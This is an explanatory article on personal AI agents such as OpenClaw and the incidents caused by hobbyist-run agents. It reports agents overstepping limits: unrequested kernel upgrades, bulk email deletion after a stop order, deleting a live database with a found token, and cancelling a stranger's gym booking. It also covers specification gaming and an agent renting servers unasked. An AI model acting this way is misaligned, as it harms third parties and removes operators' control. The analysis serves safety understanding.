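# Hobbyist and independent-researcher experiments with AI agents: the incidents they cause and the failures they reveal

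## Personal AI agents and the people who experiment with them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, reads the results and continues. A personal agent is one that an individual sets up and runs with their own accounts, credentials and money. That individual, called the operator, gives the agent its task and can stop it. Since 2023, and in far larger numbers since early 2026, hobbyists and independent researchers have run such agents on the live internet with little supervision. Some have harmed third parties, people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Some have failed in ways that laboratory tests had missed or had shown only in artificial settings, so these experiments provide evidence about how AI systems go wrong.

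### The agent loop

A chatbot takes in a message and returns text. Agent software also adds a list of tools to the model's input, such as tools for running commands, opening web pages or sending messages, with a description of each. The model can then respond with a request to use one. The software carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. Anthropic's agent software works this way and sends each tool result back to the company's Claude model as a user message.

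OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent that runs on the operator's own machine, is the example that matters most here. Suppose its operator writes from a phone: find me a free evening this week and suggest it to Anna. Going by OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, the run goes roughly like this:

1. The message arrives, and the software matches it to a session, a conversation with its own saved history.
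2. The software assembles the prompt from its base instructions, descriptions of the agent's add-on skills, the operator's own instruction files and the earlier conversation.
3. The model reads all of this and produces a request to look at the calendar.
4. The software checks that the request has the right form, runs the calendar tool and hands the result back to the model, which now asks to send Anna a message. The software does that too.
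5. The model writes a closing reply. The software delivers it to the operator and saves the record.

The software checks the form of a tool request, so a request to delete a folder passes if the folder's name is a piece of text in the right place, whatever the folder contains. Operators can add plugins that inspect requests and block them, but they have to think of doing so. By default, a single attempt can run for up to 48 hours, and the time limit restarts if the software switches to a backup model.

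Two further parts let the agent keep working while the operator is away. The first is memory. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw stores notes in plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes a log for each day and an optional, longer-lived file of facts and decisions. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake can therefore persist after the conversation that produced it and affect what the agent later does for other people and in other channels.

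The other part is a schedule, which OpenClaw runs through a "heartbeat", a timer that starts a full turn of the loop without anyone sending a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents an older version in which the timer fired every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login) and sent the model a standing prompt to read a checklist and deal with whatever needed attention. If the operator had never written a checklist, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do. According to the unofficial guide *Core concepts*, newer versions keep the checklist with the scheduled job instead of reading it from a file. The agent can also create its own timed jobs, which continue after the chat that prompted them has ended.

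OpenClaw's default instructions list work that an agent can do without asking permission, including tidying its memory files and committing and pushing its own changes, which means sending edits to a shared code repository. In practice, agents have gone further. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, runs several OpenClaw agents for its members. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how the agents installed an email system without being told how and repaired it at three in the morning. One agent emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. The page is a cheerful introduction, partly in the agents' own words, so it is weak evidence for any particular detail, but it does show that this sort of initiative seemed ordinary to the people in the lab.

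### What a typical setup holds

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists only a few requirements: an Anthropic API key (a code that lets software call a model at the key owner's expense), WhatsApp on a phone, a free program called Node.js, some comfort with the command line, and a computer that stays on, which can be an old desktop. Operators can connect another company's model instead of Anthropic's.

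With these in place, the agent has a shell, the text interface through which a person would type commands to the computer. According to an older OpenClaw security guide, shell commands run without approval by default when there is a single trusted operator. The maintainers call this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". A sandbox, which would confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the machine, is optional. The agent has a home folder, its workspace, but can work outside it, and OpenClaw describes the folder in its FAQ as "not a hard sandbox".

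The agent also has messaging accounts and a browser. If the operator has signed in to a shop or a bank in that browser, the agent may be able to act in that account. The credentials for all this are on the same disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in the program's state folder may contain secrets or private data.

The messaging defaults protect the operator from strangers more than they protect strangers from the agent. According to the newer overview in OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and ignore the message itself until the operator approves. Outgoing messages have no similar approval step, so an agent with the messaging tool can by default write across conversations and services. The difference in protection follows from the design, which assumes one trusted person per installation and treats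 outsiders mainly as possible attackers.

The soul document gives outsiders some protection. This plain-text file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's intended character, and OpenClaw loads it at every session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for", alongside encouragement to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. But the model may not follow such instructions, which the security guide describes as soft guidance, leaving hard enforcement to tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing.

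The agent may also edit its soul document. The template ends with an invitation to do so and a request to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw's guide to the file includes a prompt that operators can paste in to have the agent rewrite its own character with stronger opinions and no rules that sound corporate. This makes incidents harder to reconstruct, because the file may have changed since the model read it. Unless the operator kept old versions (the maintainers recommend a private repository for this), nobody can tell who wrote the sentence that contributed to the incident.

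### Who the experimenters are

OpenClaw's maintainers describe their program as "both a product and an experiment", and in that loose sense everyone who runs it is experimenting. Most are hobbyists, who want a useful assistant or are curious what one will do. Independent researchers set out to test something and publish the results, without an employer directing the work. Some people work in small teams, such as friends sharing a server or a group like the Bau Lab, which, unlike the friends, has a university behind it. People move easily between these roles. A hobbyist who reads the logs after their agent misbehaves and writes up the cause has done research. These groups don't include people who deliberately use agents to attack others.

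Experimenters mostly lack the review that a company's staff work under. In a well-run company, someone other than the enthusiast decides whether a new system may touch customers' data, and someone is on call when it fails. OpenClaw's own advice is that a company team sharing an agent should run it on a dedicated machine, with a dedicated browser profile and accounts and no personal logins. A personal agent's setup is understandably close to the opposite, because the agent needs access to its owner's calendar and messages to be much use.

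The cost of running an agent can push its operator toward a less secure model. OpenClaw's maintainers estimate that a heartbeat carrying the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers bill. At one heartbeat every 30 minutes, that comes to 4.8 million tokens a day before the agent has done anything useful. To cut the cost, the maintainers suggest either starting a fresh session for each heartbeat, which reduces it to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or using a cheaper model, and they give a very small one as an example. Yet their security guide warns against small models for any agent that has tools, because such models are more likely to follow instructions hidden in what they read. An operator paying out of pocket sees the bill every month but may never notice the security warning.

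A company whose agent disturbs someone else's network can usually consult lawyers, and perhaps an insurer, before it makes any statement. An individual in the same position has to decide alone whether an honest public account will be taken as a useful contribution or as an admission of wrongdoing. But individuals don't need anyone's permission to publish, and much of what outsiders know about personal agents is public for that reason.

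### A short history, 2023 to 2026

The first wave of personal AI agents came in the spring of 2023. That March, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT, an open-source program. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a goal written in ordinary language into subtasks, then worked through them in a loop with web search and file access. AutoGPT drew wide attention but finished few real tasks, and users mostly reported that it kept repeating steps and ran up bills.

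In April 2023 an anonymous user named a modified copy of Auto-GPT ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, the first of which was to destroy humanity. The program searched the web for powerful weapons, settled on a Soviet hydrogen bomb, posted about it on Twitter and got no further. The episode was weak evidence about AI because the operator had supplied the goals, but it showed that someone would give an agent such goals within weeks of the tool's release.

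OpenClaw appeared when the models had become good enough for the loop to work. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) dates its public release to November 2025. It spread in early 2026, first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and by May it had more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. A star is a bookmark, so the figure measures interest, not the number of running agents. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history.

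By the end of the summer the excitement had faded. On 31 August the maintainers released what they called OpenClaw 2.0, which was much easier to set up. At the time, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 wondered in *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (roughly, "The father of the lobster, trapped in the lobster") how many people still remembered OpenClaw. Operators have since replaced the versions of the program, and the models behind it, that were involved in several of the best-known cases.

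### Incidents and findings

An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or acted without permission, while a finding is a claim about how agents fail that others can check. The Bau Lab agent that emailed the whole lab caused at most a small incident, because nobody had told it not to. To turn this into a finding, someone would have to state a claim, such as that agents with an email account and no limit on contacts will write to people unprompted, and then run enough agents under known conditions to see how often that happens.

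Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 34 test tasks in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*. In every task with an ambiguous instruction, it guessed the missing details instead of asking and acted on the guess, for instance by deleting files broadly. The finding is narrow because it rests on one model, MiniMax M2.1, and a handful of ambiguous tasks. But the researchers published their materials, so others can repeat the test with another model.

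Incidents accumulate much faster than findings, partly because even a low failure rate is likely to produce a failure over enough tasks. Hu and colleagues note that if each task goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 5%, that chance is above 92% for 50 tasks, which an always-on agent might get through in a couple of days. Real tasks are not independent, since they share a model and a memory file, so failures will tend to cluster. A single incident therefore doesn't show whether an agent fails rarely or often.

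Case reports fall somewhere in the middle. They are detailed accounts of a single incident, usually from someone involved. An operator's account of a gym booking, or of an agent's attempt to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing, can show how a failure unfolded but not how often such failures happen.

### What each observer can see

How much people can learn about an incident depends on their role in it, and the operator can learn the most. OpenClaw saves transcripts of messages, file contents and command output on the operator's disk, and the operator knows what they asked the agent to do, which is often disputed. But the chat window hides heartbeat prompts and the routine replies to them, though the transcript can retain both. Under the older default, heartbeats also sent no message to the operator's phone. An operator who relies on the chat may therefore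 honestly believe the agent was idle. Transcripts record what the model wrote and did, but the reasons it gave may not be why it acted. The operator also has a reputation to protect when describing the incident.

People affected by an agent see only its outward actions, such as an email, a proposed change to their code or a burst of traffic from an unfamiliar address. They can establish what happened to them, and often when, more reliably than the agent's operator can. But they cannot see whether a human ordered the action, approved it or did not know about it. If the agent uses its operator's own account, they may not even know that an agent was involved.

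Researchers who stage a test choose the conditions, so they can see things that neither party to a real incident can. Hu and colleagues fixed the model and the set of tools, recorded every message and tool call, and planted traps such as an empty document for the agent to summarize. When a task required a real account, they had the agent write its intended action to a file and counted the action as done. This protects strangers and shows what the agent would have attempted, but it leaves out any reply from a stranger. Several of the incidents that drew attention in 2026 depended on what an agent did after someone replied to it.

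Outsiders who were neither involved in an incident nor running a test have to work from traces such as public posts, code histories and timestamps, which are hard to fake in bulk but often easy to misread. Hu and colleagues note that when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in early 2026 for its bots' apparent autonomy, reporters had no independent confirmation that bots had written the posts. People may have written some of them. Jin and colleagues list traceability, the ability to link an action back to the agent and person behind it, among the open problems. For now, an outsider who wants to know whether a person typed a given message usually has to ask the operator for the transcript.

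## What operators report about their own agents

Some operators voluntarily publish what they find in their agents' logs. Four of the best-known accounts come from people who work in AI or software. Each had given an agent a small task and enough access to do much more.

### A desktop that would not start

The oldest case dates from 2024, before OpenClaw existed, and AI companies have replaced the models of that time several times since. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was using a small program that let Anthropic's Claude run commands on his laptop and read the output. He wanted to log in to his desktop computer over SSH, a standard way of typing commands on another machine, but he did not know its address on his local network. He asked the agent whether it could find the machine and log in with his username, then walked away and forgot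 about it.

Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes Shlegeris's post on X about what he found ten minutes later. The agent had located the desktop and logged in, which was all he had asked for. It had then looked over the system and begun upgrading software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the installer was slow, the agent investigated why. When the upgrade finished and the machine still lacked the new kernel, it edited the settings of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris saw some of this and let it continue because he was amused, but the desktop no longer booted afterwards.

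In a loop like this one, the run ends when the model stops calling tools. The request didn't specify that the job ended with the login, and the model kept calling them.

Neowin also reports, in its own summary, that Shlegeris had asked the agent to do routine maintenance, including software updates, but the post it quotes contradicts this. The discrepancy matters because the agent took on a job nobody had given it, which is a different kind of failure from botching an upgrade its operator wanted.

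### An inbox and a company's database

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email. By her account on X, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger and filled the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. OpenClaw made room through compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. Yue concluded that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent started deleting email in bulk. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

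Yue blamed herself for what she called a rookie mistake, but she also suggested that compaction had removed the instruction. That explanation makes her account more useful because others can test it. Anyone with a disposable inbox could run the same task with and without compaction and see whether the instruction survives.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost much more that April. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it hit a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it allowed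 every other operation too. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there as well, so a single request deleted both. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane published a long account blaming mainly Cursor and Railway. Railway later recovered the data. The most widely shared part of the account was the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, which it wrote when Crane demanded an explanation. The confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because the conversation already contained both the rules and the accusation when the model wrote it. The record of commands, the token's permissions and the location of the backups are much better evidence.

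### The gym booking

The smallest of the four losses has received the closest scrutiny. It happened in April 2026 and became widely known on 10 August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported it, using only the operator's first name. The BBC then identified him as Andrew Bird of Melbourne, who runs an AI document company. SigmaLive republished the BBC's report as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

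Bird already used OpenClaw, running on Claude Opus 4.6, through WhatsApp to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. Popular classes at his gym filled quickly, and he was tired of refreshing the booking page, so he told the agent to book his classes.

The agent found that it could get around the gym's limit on how far ahead members may book by using the booking software's API, an interface through which programs send requests directly. It told Bird within minutes, according to the ABC report that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild*.

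Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent reported that the API did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on the waitlist, which moved Bird up to third.

He told the agent to undo the change. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reproduces the agent's reply, which most other coverage left out. The operations for making a reservation and joining a waitlist checked the user's identity and returned a 403 error, a standard refusal, to anyone acting for another member. Only cancellation lacked the check. The agent therefore could not put the stranger back on the list, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end.

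Bird then had the agent email the software provider about the flaw, and he approved the message before it went out. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place. The provider told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, so it has neither confirmed nor denied the story.

### Two versions of one evening

Bird had told the story himself in April in a post titled *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, which he later deleted without explanation. Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company had just decided not to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Most of the post is about what such a model might do if a weaker one could find a flaw in a gym's software by accident.

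Bird wrote in his post that the agent could cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waitlist, but not that it had removed anyone. He also left out his own question about the waitlist and the failed attempt to reverse the removal. Someone who read the post in April would have thought that a helpful agent had found a security flaw and reported it when told to. ABC reported that the agent had first used the flaw against another customer.

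The two versions agree fairly well on the technical details. Both describe a missing check on cancellations and bookings made too early, by months in Bird's account and by several weeks in the passage Schneier quotes. Bird also wrote that the agent's email to the provider compared the broken operations with the ones that checked permissions correctly, which matches the message about 403 codes that surfaced four months later. Agreement on such a mundane detail makes it less likely that he invented the episode for the press, but both versions come from Bird and his agent, so neither independently confirms the other.

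Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the most upvoted comment in a Reddit thread about the case dismissed Bird's claims because he has a commercial interest in making agents look powerful. But someone making up a story to show off what agents can do would probably have put the most dramatic part, a stranger being thrown off a waitlist, in the first version. Bird may have left it out because his post, which appeared on the website of the AI company Affinda, went on to argue that generous permissions for agents are worth the risk, and the incident makes that argument less persuasive. He may also have thought that the flaw was the newsworthy part, or have been wary of publicly admitting to something that might be unlawful.

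### How far the question invited the act

Florian Roth, a security researcher, objected on X that the agent had not acted on its own. Bird had explicitly asked whether it could move him to first place, and the gym offered no legitimate way to do that. The Next Web, which reported the objection, replied that the agent had cancelled the stranger's reservation before Bird asked for anything.

If that were true, Bird's question could not have invited what the agent did. But in the ABC passage that Schneier quotes, Bird asks first and the agent has to "come back" with its report. The BBC's account and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) give the same order. The other reading may come from the agent's message, which told Bird that he had moved up "already", a word that fits either order. Without the full transcript, the version in which he asked first has better support.

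Roth has a point about the goal, since Bird wanted to get past three people who had joined the list before him. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget asked whether Bird was supposed to have requested a gym class *without any hacking*. That is a good defense of the first request but a weaker one of the second, because Bird knew by then that the agent had got around one of the gym's limits, and another workaround should not have come as a complete surprise.

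Bird had asked whether something was possible, so the agent could have replied that the API would probably allow it and that another member would lose their place. If the agent needed to test the flaw, it could have done so without involving a stranger. Security testers commonly open two accounts of their own and try to cancel one account's booking from the other.

Part of the trouble is that people often use "can you" to give an order. Shlegeris used the same words when he wanted his agent to log in to his desktop. An agent that treats such questions as instructions will usually do what its operator wants. Hu and colleagues saw related behavior in their audit of OpenClaw, where the agent guessed at ambiguous requests instead of asking. A wrong guess does little harm if the agent can reverse it. Here the agent cancelled a real person's reservation and apparently found out that it could not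 restore the booking only when Bird asked afterwards.

Bird said that he had no intention of taking anyone's place, and his immediate attempt to reverse the removal supports this. The wish to jump the queue was his, but the agent chose to fulfil it by removing someone, on a live system, without asking him first.

### Specification gaming

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system achieves the literal goal in a way its author did not want. The specification is whatever defines success for the system, which in Bird's case was a chat message. His first request is a clear example.

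The message specified an outcome, a place in a class, but left out conditions that any gym member would take for granted, such as waiting until bookings open. The classes filled up fast, so getting a place was hard under those conditions, but the agent's tools also let it book in easier ways that violated them. An agent that looks for any sequence of actions leading to the outcome will tend to find the easy one, unless its training, its instructions or the booking system rules it out. Nothing ruled it out here, and the agent broke the gym's rule to get Bird his classes.

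The removal fits the definition less well. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the agent had interpreted the goal literally. A strictly literal answer to Bird's question would have been yes or no, but her description works if the agent took the goal to be a better position on the list. Bird's number fell from four to three because the agent had removed someone. It would also have fallen to three if that person had changed their mind about the class, so the number alone doesn't show whether the way it fell was acceptable. In advice issued the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, similarly described the removal as an action that achieved the requested task in an unintended way (ASD, 2026).

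Graham Barlow of TechRadar, quoted by The Next Web, thinks agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating". He now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. The gym transcript only partly supports his diagnosis. In its messages to Bird, the agent called the missing check a security bug, so it could recognize, at least after the fact, that the system should have refused the request, yet it had gone ahead anyway. Barlow's extra line may still help by making the limit part of the task, but Yue had given her agent an equally plain instruction, and the agent had lost it by the time it was needed.

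Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* treats the gym booking as a small instance of a general pattern in which humans set the objective and agents improvise the means. This fairly describes dozens of incidents, but it covers several failures that need different remedies. Shlegeris's agent reached its literal goal by legitimate means and then kept going, so a clear stopping point might have saved his desktop. By Yue's own diagnosis, her agent lost a condition she had stated, which is a problem with how the software stores instructions. The PocketOS agent tried to repair something with a credential that should never have allowed the deletion. A better-worded goal would have helped Bird more than Yue or Crane.

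### What the accounts are worth

The removed gym member's missing reservation would probably have passed for a glitch if Bird hadn't reported the cause. People outside Meta heard that a safety instruction could disappear during a long task only because Yue disclosed it. Some of what operators disclose also counts against them, which makes it more believable. Shlegeris, for example, volunteered that he watched his agent editing the boot settings and let it continue.

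The operators' motives are mainly useful for judging what they may leave out. Crane's customers had lost bookings, and a long list of his suppliers' failings served him better than a close look at why his company had left such a powerful token in a file. Bird's post argued for giving agents more freedom, and it omitted the person who paid for it. Shlegeris and Yue both work on AI safety, where people are receptive to stories about agents that overstep. None of this shows that anyone made anything up.

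People who comment on the accounts also have interests. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any agent software and that the latest models from the top companies usually refuse this kind of request. He is probably right about the first point. Bird's post casts some doubt on the second, because it names Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model that had come out only about two months earlier. TechRepublic notes that Anthropic had warned in its own documentation for that model that it could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking permission.

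People who retell a case also introduce errors. Neowin got Shlegeris's task wrong, and The Next Web probably got the order of events at the gym wrong. Both errors concern what the operator had asked for and when, which matters most in deciding who was at fault. The operator's own words are the better source where they survive.

Operators seldom repeat the run they describe, and often they can't do so ethically. A second attempt at the gym would have taken a place from another stranger. The security firm Aikido instead built a mock gym with the two reported flaws and gave the same model ten conversations in OpenClaw. TechRepublic reports that the agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of them and cancelled another user's reservation in two. These results make Bird's story more plausible but don't prove it. They also show that a single run can miss a failure. Going by those ten conversations,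 Bird would have seen early bookings almost every time, but he could easily have used the same agent for the same task without seeing anyone removed.

The cases that reach the public are also a biased selection. Bird's post about the gym incident drew little notice in April. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests, and the same gym incident became an international story within a day. Failures that operators never noticed, or thought too embarrassing to describe, are missing.

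Legal risk may also discourage operators from disclosing what their agents did. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, but that the user, among others, might be. According to The Next Web's summary of his view, much depends on what the user authorized and which risks were reasonably foreseeable. In the gym case, a complete transcript would help to settle both questions, so an operator worried about liability has a reason to release only a few messages.

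## An agent's attempt to scan a hobbyist network

On 9 May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network that volunteers run to practice internet routing. Nearly all of the available information comes from the people the agent approached. Its operator, who used the name JertLinc, left only a few short messages. Four days later Lan Tian, one of the participants, published a long account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), which reproduces the agent's request and extracts from the volunteers' chat. Lan Tian warns that the extracts may omit unrelated discussion and group related remarks together, so they are a better guide to what people said than to the exact order in which they said it.

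### DN42 and port scans

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbors which addresses they can reach. A mistake in those announcements can cut off a company or even a country, so the real internet is a bad place to learn. People can learn on DN42 (short for Decentralized Network 42) instead. Participants link their machines through VPNs, which are encrypted tunnels over the ordinary internet, and run BGP and other backbone technology across the links. Some are practicing before they take on a network of their own on the real internet.

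To join DN42, a newcomer reads the guide, generates encryption keys and sends a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files that its maintainers can accept or reject) to add their network to a shared registry. They then have to find a participant willing to connect to it. The effort is deliberate, and the project's *Policies* wiki page asks participants not to run gateways that let outsiders straight in, because people are supposed to learn by building their own connection.

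A port scan finds out which services the machines on a network offer. Each address has 65,535 usable ports, numbered channels on which programs can listen for connections. Web servers usually listen on port 443, and SSH, the remote login that Shlegeris's agent used, on port 22. In the most common kind of scan, the scanner sends the packet that would normally open a connection. The machine accepts if a program is listening and usually refuses if none is, though a firewall may discard the packet without replying. By trying many ports on many addresses, the scanner builds a list of open services, and a few more packets will often reveal which software runs each one.

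DN42's participants are used to scans, and many don't mind them. Lan Tian explains that a scan shows people how their network looks from outside, which may differ from the view from inside if they have misconfigured a firewall or a routing program. But a fast scan can swamp a small server or its network link. It can also alarm the person who runs the server, since an attacker looking for a weak spot starts the same way. Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* that even harmless scans create noise for administrators watching for attacks.

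### From a request to five rented servers

The agent began by opening an issue, a public ticket, on the site that hosts DN42's registry. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it fully connected "in order to create an index of the network". It said its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories and asked whether an administrator could do the registration. It also gave a deadline of the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, would expire.

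The volunteers told the agent to read the guide and closed the issue. When it replied that it needed explicit permission from its user to write code, they told it to ask its user.

At first the volunteers were more puzzled than worried. About two months earlier, another agent had sent DN42 a good pull request, although its network never appeared in the routing table. In the chat, one participant said this new agent "didn't even try". Another thought the message did not sound much like an agent's and said the talk of deadlines "rings my scam bell". A maintainer known as burble was uneasy about the word "index". Participants can already download daily records of which networks are active, so anyone who wanted more presumably wanted to find individual machines, which would require scanning.

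The operator gave permission, and later that day the agent sent its pull request. tutorialoflife's *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's account, describes the plan. The agent had rented five large AWS servers and proposed to scan all of fd00::/8, the block of private IPv6 addresses that includes DN42's, once an hour at a combined speed of 100 gigabits per second. The agent argued that its data gathering would remain "unobtrusive" because such powerful machines would finish quickly. But many participants run their part of DN42 on small rented servers with connections of 100 megabits to one gigabit per second.

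The agent had stopped to ask before adding a few lines to a registry, but it appears to have rented the servers on its own initiative. Its instructions restricted the harmless registry edit but not the expensive server rental. It then used the expense as an argument, repeatedly reminding the maintainers that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

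### What the volunteers did

Some of them took the proposal seriously and explained that the proposed speed was far too high for the network's links and that the numbers for IPv6 made no sense. The agent revised parts of the plan and defended others.

Meanwhile, Lan Tian writes, the people in the chat channel reached "a silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's AWS resources. Lan Tian titles this part of the story "Gaslighting the AI Agent". The volunteers had the agent work out how long its scan would take. They also asked it for a way to opt out, and by the end of the exchange the agent had searched the chat for users and built a website about them that included each participant's "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level".

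burble also sent it to a tarpit, a site that generates endless nonsense to trap AI programs that collect text. This did not work. The agent reported that the page "simply displays an enumeration of random words" and contained no feedback it could act on. It could evidently tell that random words were worthless, yet it had gone along with an absurd exercise conducted in ordinary sentences. That is only one agent on one day, but people who hope to protect a site with gibberish might want to try the comparison properly.

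### The shutdown and the bill

The operator stopped the agent about a day after it first appeared, and explained on the pull request that there were "much charges on card". In the same message, the operator asked the maintainers to accept the request anyway, and said the next agent would be smaller, with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second.

On 10 May, someone claiming to be the same user emailed DN42's mailing list to ask for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to cover what they said was a $6,531.30 AWS bill. The volunteers refused, and one replied that DN42 was not a foundation with millions to hand out. The user dropped the matter and left the chat room. The operator later wrote that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

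The agent never joined DN42, so the planned scan did not happen. No one's server went down, and the harm to the volunteers was a day's distraction and an odd website about them.

The word "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's headline is stronger than the evidence supports. The operator complained of a high bill, but in the same message planned to rent more computing for another agent, which a bankrupt person would be unlikely to do. The operator's circumstances are unknown, though, and a debt of $1,894 could be serious for a student or someone in a country with low wages.

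The size of the bill is uncertain too. tutorialoflife's author, who wrote the post with AI assistance, says they did not verify the figure, which comes from a person who was asking for money at the time. Five servers are also unlikely to account for it. AWS charges a little over $2 an hour for the type of machine the agent chose, at least in its cheaper regions, so five cost roughly $260 a day, or about 4% of the reported total. If the bill was real, most of it must have come from something else. AWS charges for data that leaves its servers, and Lan Tian's account has a section on wasting outbound data. There may also have been more machines than the pull request listed, since the volunteer who turned down the request for donations mentioned "30 aws servers".

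The participant who suspected a scam may therefore have had reason to, and tutorialoflife quotes a reader on the forum Hacker News who wondered whether the whole affair was performance art. The exchanges themselves are better attested, because many people saw them on a public site and in a busy chat channel. The only evidence of what happened inside the AWS account is what the agent and its operator said.

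If the bill was real, the operator may have had little warning of it. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers cites the case and reports that cloud billing runs about a day behind what agents spend, which is about as long as this agent ran.

### What the scan would have taken

DN42 has addresses of two kinds, and the difference between them decides whether a complete scan is possible.

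Its main block of older, IPv4 addresses is 172.20.0.0/14. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and "/14" means that the first 14 are fixed, which leaves 18 bits free and gives 2^18 = 262,144 addresses. To try every port on every one of them, a scanner needs

262,144 × 65,535 ≈ 17.2 billion probes.

At a million probes per second, that takes 17,180 seconds, or about 4.8 hours. The smallest possible probe takes up 84 bytes on an Ethernet cable, including the required gap between packets, so a million per second comes to roughly 670 megabits per second, which a single ordinary server can send.

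Repeating the full scan every hour, as the agent wanted to do for IPv6, would take 4.8 million probes per second, or 3.2 gigabits per second. This is about a thirtieth of the capacity the agent said it needed, but several times what a participant with a one-gigabit link could carry. All of the traffic would have entered DN42 through the participants who agreed to connect to the agent, so it would have affected them first. Spread over a week, the same scan needs only about 28,000 probes per second, or 19 megabits per second, which many home connections could manage. The slower scan would lose very little information, because most people's open ports don't change from hour to hour.

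The IPv6 range, fd00::/8, is far larger. It fixes only eight of an address's 128 bits, which leaves 2^120 possible addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36. The smallest block that DN42 will route separately is a /64, which contains 2^64 addresses. At the agent's full 100 gigabits per second, sending one small probe to each address in a single /64 would take about 3,900 years. In the chat, burble had roughly estimated on the order of a thousand years, which is close enough. The full range contains 2^56 blocks of that size, or about 72 quadrillion.

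So the five servers were far more than scanning the IPv4 range required, and no number of servers would have been enough for the IPv6 range. People who survey IPv6 networks start from addresses that are likely to be in use, which they collect from sources such as domain name records. DN42's registry and daily routing records would have narrowed the search in the same way, at almost no cost. The agent could have discovered the problem from the "/8" in its proposal before it rented anything.

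### Scanning etiquette

DN42 has no technical means of enforcing rules on port scans, but its wiki page *Network / Port scans* lists two "rules of politeness" that have "become established over time": announcing the scan on the mailing list beforehand and letting people opt out. Lan Tian adds a third, keeping the request rate reasonable.

Following the second rule takes some work because DN42 has no standard way for a network to opt out of scans. Participants have discussed using BGP, the registry or the mailing list for this, and the wiki has an opt-out table, but it contains only a made-up example. An agent would therefore have to ask on the mailing list and wait for replies.

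The best-known advice on scanning the wider internet dates from 2013. The year before, an anonymous researcher wanted to scan the entire public IPv4 internet, around four billion addresses. The researcher had noticed that many routers and other small devices accepted an empty or factory-set password, and put a small scanning program on about 420,000 of them. The researcher published the results in March 2013 as the *Internet Census 2012*, free for anyone to use. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, later confirmed that the scan took place after finding traces of it in its own traffic records.

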